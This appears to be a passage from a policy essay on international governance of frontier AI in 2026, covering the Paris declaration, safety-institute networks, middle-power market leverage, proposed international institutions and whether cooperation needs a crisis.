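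Governments and companies jointly promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public collection of evaluation results that omits sensitive details. The governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers and recognised a need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage in other countries. If those laws made developers pay for harm to outsiders, they would correct the incentive to take too little care.

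The wording leaves the signatories a lot of freedom. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with existing practices, which could mean carrying on as before. On incident reports, the signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Their firmest promise is strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. But the main national authority for OpenAI and Anthropic is the American government, which hasn't signed and opposes most new rules. The declaration has no deadlines, inspectors or penalties, though European governments can still enforce their own laws on companies that do business in Europe.

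#### The Norwegian–Finnish call

On 21 September, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in issuing the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which declared that people must keep control of AI (Aguirre, *Statement*, Future of Life Institute, 2026). The Paris signatories later cited the call as part of the groundwork for their own text. At least three governments (Finland, Norway and France) pressed for stronger controls in September and signed in Paris in November, so a core group may be forming.

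The call can help like-minded governments find one another and agree on what to ask for. It has little direct effect on the danger, because the number of countries that endorse human control matters much less than whether any of them is home to a frontier developer.

#### The safety institutes

Government institutes that test advanced AI formed an international network in 2024. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, and it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Paris signatories want the network to make test methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in other regions.

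Britain's institute shows how much influence a public body can gain through expertise. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Anthropic gave the institute early access to its Mythos models so that it could look for weaknesses before anyone used them in critical infrastructure. The institute also brought together more than 100 experts to write the International AI Safety Report, for which over thirty governments nominated advisers.

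Finding a dangerous flaw in an AI model is a best-shot task, so one good institute with access can do it for everyone. But the institute needs the company's permission to look inside an unreleased model. The rest of the world benefits only if the institute can share what it finds and the company fixes the flaw. A network of testers can spread good methods quickly, but it would need support from governments to stop a release.

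### Could other countries use their markets?

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that "middle powers", meaning influential countries other than the United States and China, make access to their combined markets conditional on safety. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their plan, which names India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union. AI companies would have to accept pre-release testing and independent audits. The participating governments would share testing facilities and a system for reporting incidents.

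Suppose a developer makes a profit of 50 a year, including 0.5 in each of thirty countries. If tests and audits cost it 2 a year, no single country can insist on them, because the developer would rather leave that market and lose 0.5 than pay 2. If all thirty demand the same tests, the developer would lose 15 by refusing, so it complies. The tests have to be the same because, if each country demanded its own version at a cost of 2, the developer would have to pay 60 to keep a profit of 15, and it would leave all thirty markets.

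But if the thirty countries told the developer to delay its next model, and the delay would cost it 20, the developer would give up their markets instead. The bloc can therefore secure only precautions that cost the developer less than 15. Nordhaus's climate club had a similar limit.

The bloc also has to be willing to carry out its threat. Losing a leading AI system could hurt the bloc's own companies and hospitals more than it hurt the developer, and each member would be tempted to let the developer back in while the others held firm. The American government might retaliate with tariffs. A law that applied from the start would be more credible than a threat to withdraw a product people already relied on.

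Some developers would be out of the bloc's reach. A company that sells mainly in its home market outside the bloc would lose little if the bloc excluded it, and anyone can copy an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the files needed to run it. A rule that covered only products sold within the bloc would also miss systems that a company used only internally. The bloc could cover those systems by making market access depend on how a company runs all its AI systems, wherever it uses them, but checking this would require much more intrusive audits.

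Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, give reasons to doubt that middle powers want such a confrontation. They find that worries about losing access to frontier AI have made these countries less keen on strict rules. In the European Union, pressure from industry and fear of an American backlash have helped shift attention from safety towards competitiveness.

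Several of the same countries have stronger leverage through the chip supply chain. Japan supplies chipmaking equipment and materials, and South Korea dominates advanced memory. Three well-placed states, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, already use export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to restrict what China can buy. Using that power against American developers would be far more hostile than requiring a safety test. Japan and South Korea have instead joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains and reduce dependence on China.

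A bloc of middle powers probably has enough leverage to make the largest commercial developers accept common tests and report incidents. That would be worthwhile, but it is unlikely to get either superpower to slow down.

### Which institution for which good?

Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, describe four international institutions for advanced AI. They leave open whether states should create new bodies or give the work to existing ones. How many states each institution needs depends partly on the kind of good it would supply.

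| Institution | Precedents | Good it would supply | Who it needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific commission | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Shared knowledge, mostly a summation good | Experts from many countries, and developers that share evidence | Political pressure, and limited research to review |
| Standards and monitoring body | International civil aviation and atomic energy agencies | Common precautions, a weakest-link good, and possibly mutual restraint | Every state with a frontier developer | Giving states a reason to join, and keeping rules up to date |
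| Access partnership | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries | Use of advanced AI, a club good | Donors, companies and recipient countries | Spreading useful systems without spreading dangerous ones |
| Joint safety project | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Safety methods, often a best-shot good | A few rich states, and companies that give access to their models | Drawing researchers away from the companies |

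The joint safety project needs the fewest governments. Britain, Canada and Japan could fund one together without asking China or the United States. But CERN is only a partly encouraging precedent. Physicists work together there because they need a machine that few countries could afford alone, and member governments control access to it. Safety researchers need to study models that private companies already own. If the companies refuse access, even a well-funded laboratory may have to work on weaker systems and could miss problems that appear only in the strongest ones.

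A scientific commission benefits from wide membership because governments are more likely to trust findings that their own experts helped produce. The UN's Scientific Panel already does much of the work such a commission would do.

The standards and monitoring body is the hardest to set up as a club. If it only wrote standards, a group of willing states could start it and invite others to adopt those standards. But if it also monitored compliance, the absence of either the United States or China would leave a large part of frontier development unchecked and give the other less reason to accept inspections. Ho and colleagues suggest rewarding states that join with access to advanced AI. Members can withhold access from outsiders, unlike safety, so it is a promising incentive for countries that cannot build such systems, but it offers very little to a country that already has its own.

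### Waiting for a crisis

"Breaking the deadlock on AI governance", published in March 2026 by the British think tank Chatham House, argues that better summits won't solve the basic problem. The United States has no incentive to limit its companies through treaties when it can regulate them at home, and China can't accept inspections that would expose confidential models and training methods. Rapid progress may therefore be possible only after an AI crisis makes inaction too damaging.

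Wilkinson and colleagues base this on earlier crises. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster led states to agree on international nuclear safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules for banks. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware attacks led governments to strengthen their cybersecurity agencies. They treat the disjointed response to Covid-19 as a warning.

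These cases show that a crisis can produce cooperation, but they are weaker evidence that cooperation needs one. States agreed to intensify the smallpox campaign without a sudden new disaster, and the Biological Weapons Convention did not follow a biological attack. Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet more than six years later states still hadn't finished the Pandemic Agreement. A fair test would also have to count crises that changed nothing and agreements reached without a crisis.

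Events since March fit the argument only in part. The US–China channel and the Paris Declaration are modest agreements that followed a modest crisis, the attack on Hugging Face. But the United States and China had already agreed in May, two months before the attack, to hold talks on AI. Wilkinson and colleagues also accept that states can coordinate on narrow subjects without a crisis, so the November agreements would contradict their argument only if those agreements led to binding limits.

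A crisis may also make states less willing to cooperate. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that American companies must stay ahead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In the two-developer game, an accident would encourage restraint if it convinced both sides that the danger was greater, but it could make one side race harder if it convinced that side that its rival was reckless.

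For existential risk, the biggest problem with waiting for a warning accident is that the first serious accident might be irrecoverable. If serious but recoverable AI accidents were nine times as likely as irrecoverable ones, there would still be a 10 per cent chance that the irrecoverable kind came first. Nobody knows the real ratio, so relying on a warning is a gamble even if governments would be sure to respond to it.

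The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on whether a crisis is necessary. It recommends that governments draft treaties in advance, agree on which risks are unacceptable, give safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and develop ways to shut down models quickly. Chatham House finds that crises mostly activate existing arrangements and seldom create new ones. This makes the weak agreements of 2026 more valuable than they look. If the incident channel had staff and tested procedures, two governments could use it on the first day of an emergency.

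### Clubs and the UN

The Center on International Cooperation describes AI governance as proceeding at three scales at once: like-minded coalitions, the narrow US–China deal and the UN's universal processes. It suggests that the first two might eventually meet in the UN processes. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) likewise see strengthening the existing institutions and the links between them as the more desirable and realistic option.

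Whether a club helps or undermines the UN depends largely on whether outsiders can use what it produces. A testing method that the safety institutes publish is useful to Barbados, which had no part in writing it, and a UN body could adopt it as a standard. The Paris signatories promised a public collection of test results, and their declaration is open to new members. The US–China channel could also become more useful to outsiders if the two governments agreed to pass on warnings that concern other countries, perhaps through the UN.

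Clubs that exist to gain an advantage over outsiders are more likely to compete with the UN. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, contrasts Pax Silica, which has 26 signatories, with China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which has 37 members. If each group wrote its own safety tests, developers could choose the easier set, and a country that depended on both groups for technology might have to satisfy both sets. The division is not yet rigid, since Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, and within days of signing a Pax Silica declaration in November, Australia agreed to hold talks with China on AI safety.

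Each club also takes up officials' time. A small foreign ministry may have one person who follows AI, and that person can't attend every summit. For such countries, a single UN meeting takes much less staff time than membership of several groups, so the UN would still be useful if clubs did most of the technical work.

Three meetings in 2027 will bring together different sets of countries. The second Global Dialogue, in New York in May, is open to every UN member and could show whether countries outside the clubs are willing to use common tests and a shared definition of a serious incident. Another general declaration about human control would show much less, since 22 governments have already made one.

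LaForge and Orr want the middle powers to use the Geneva summit in June to present a joint safety programme and agree on red lines for frontier AI. The clearest sign of progress would be several large markets announcing the same testing requirement and the date it becomes law. By the summit, the Paris signatories will also have had seven months to publish some test results in a common format.

The G20 summit in Manchester in December is the smallest of the three, but its members include the United States, China and all the middle powers that LaForge and Orr name, counting the European Union as one. It therefore brings together the states that could restrain frontier developers directly and those that could restrict their markets. Britain can put AI on the agenda but can't make the United States and China agree. If their incident channel is working by then, they could show it by publishing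 their threshold for an alert. If they have also written down the "joint guardrails", the other members can see whether these limit what American and Chinese developers may build.
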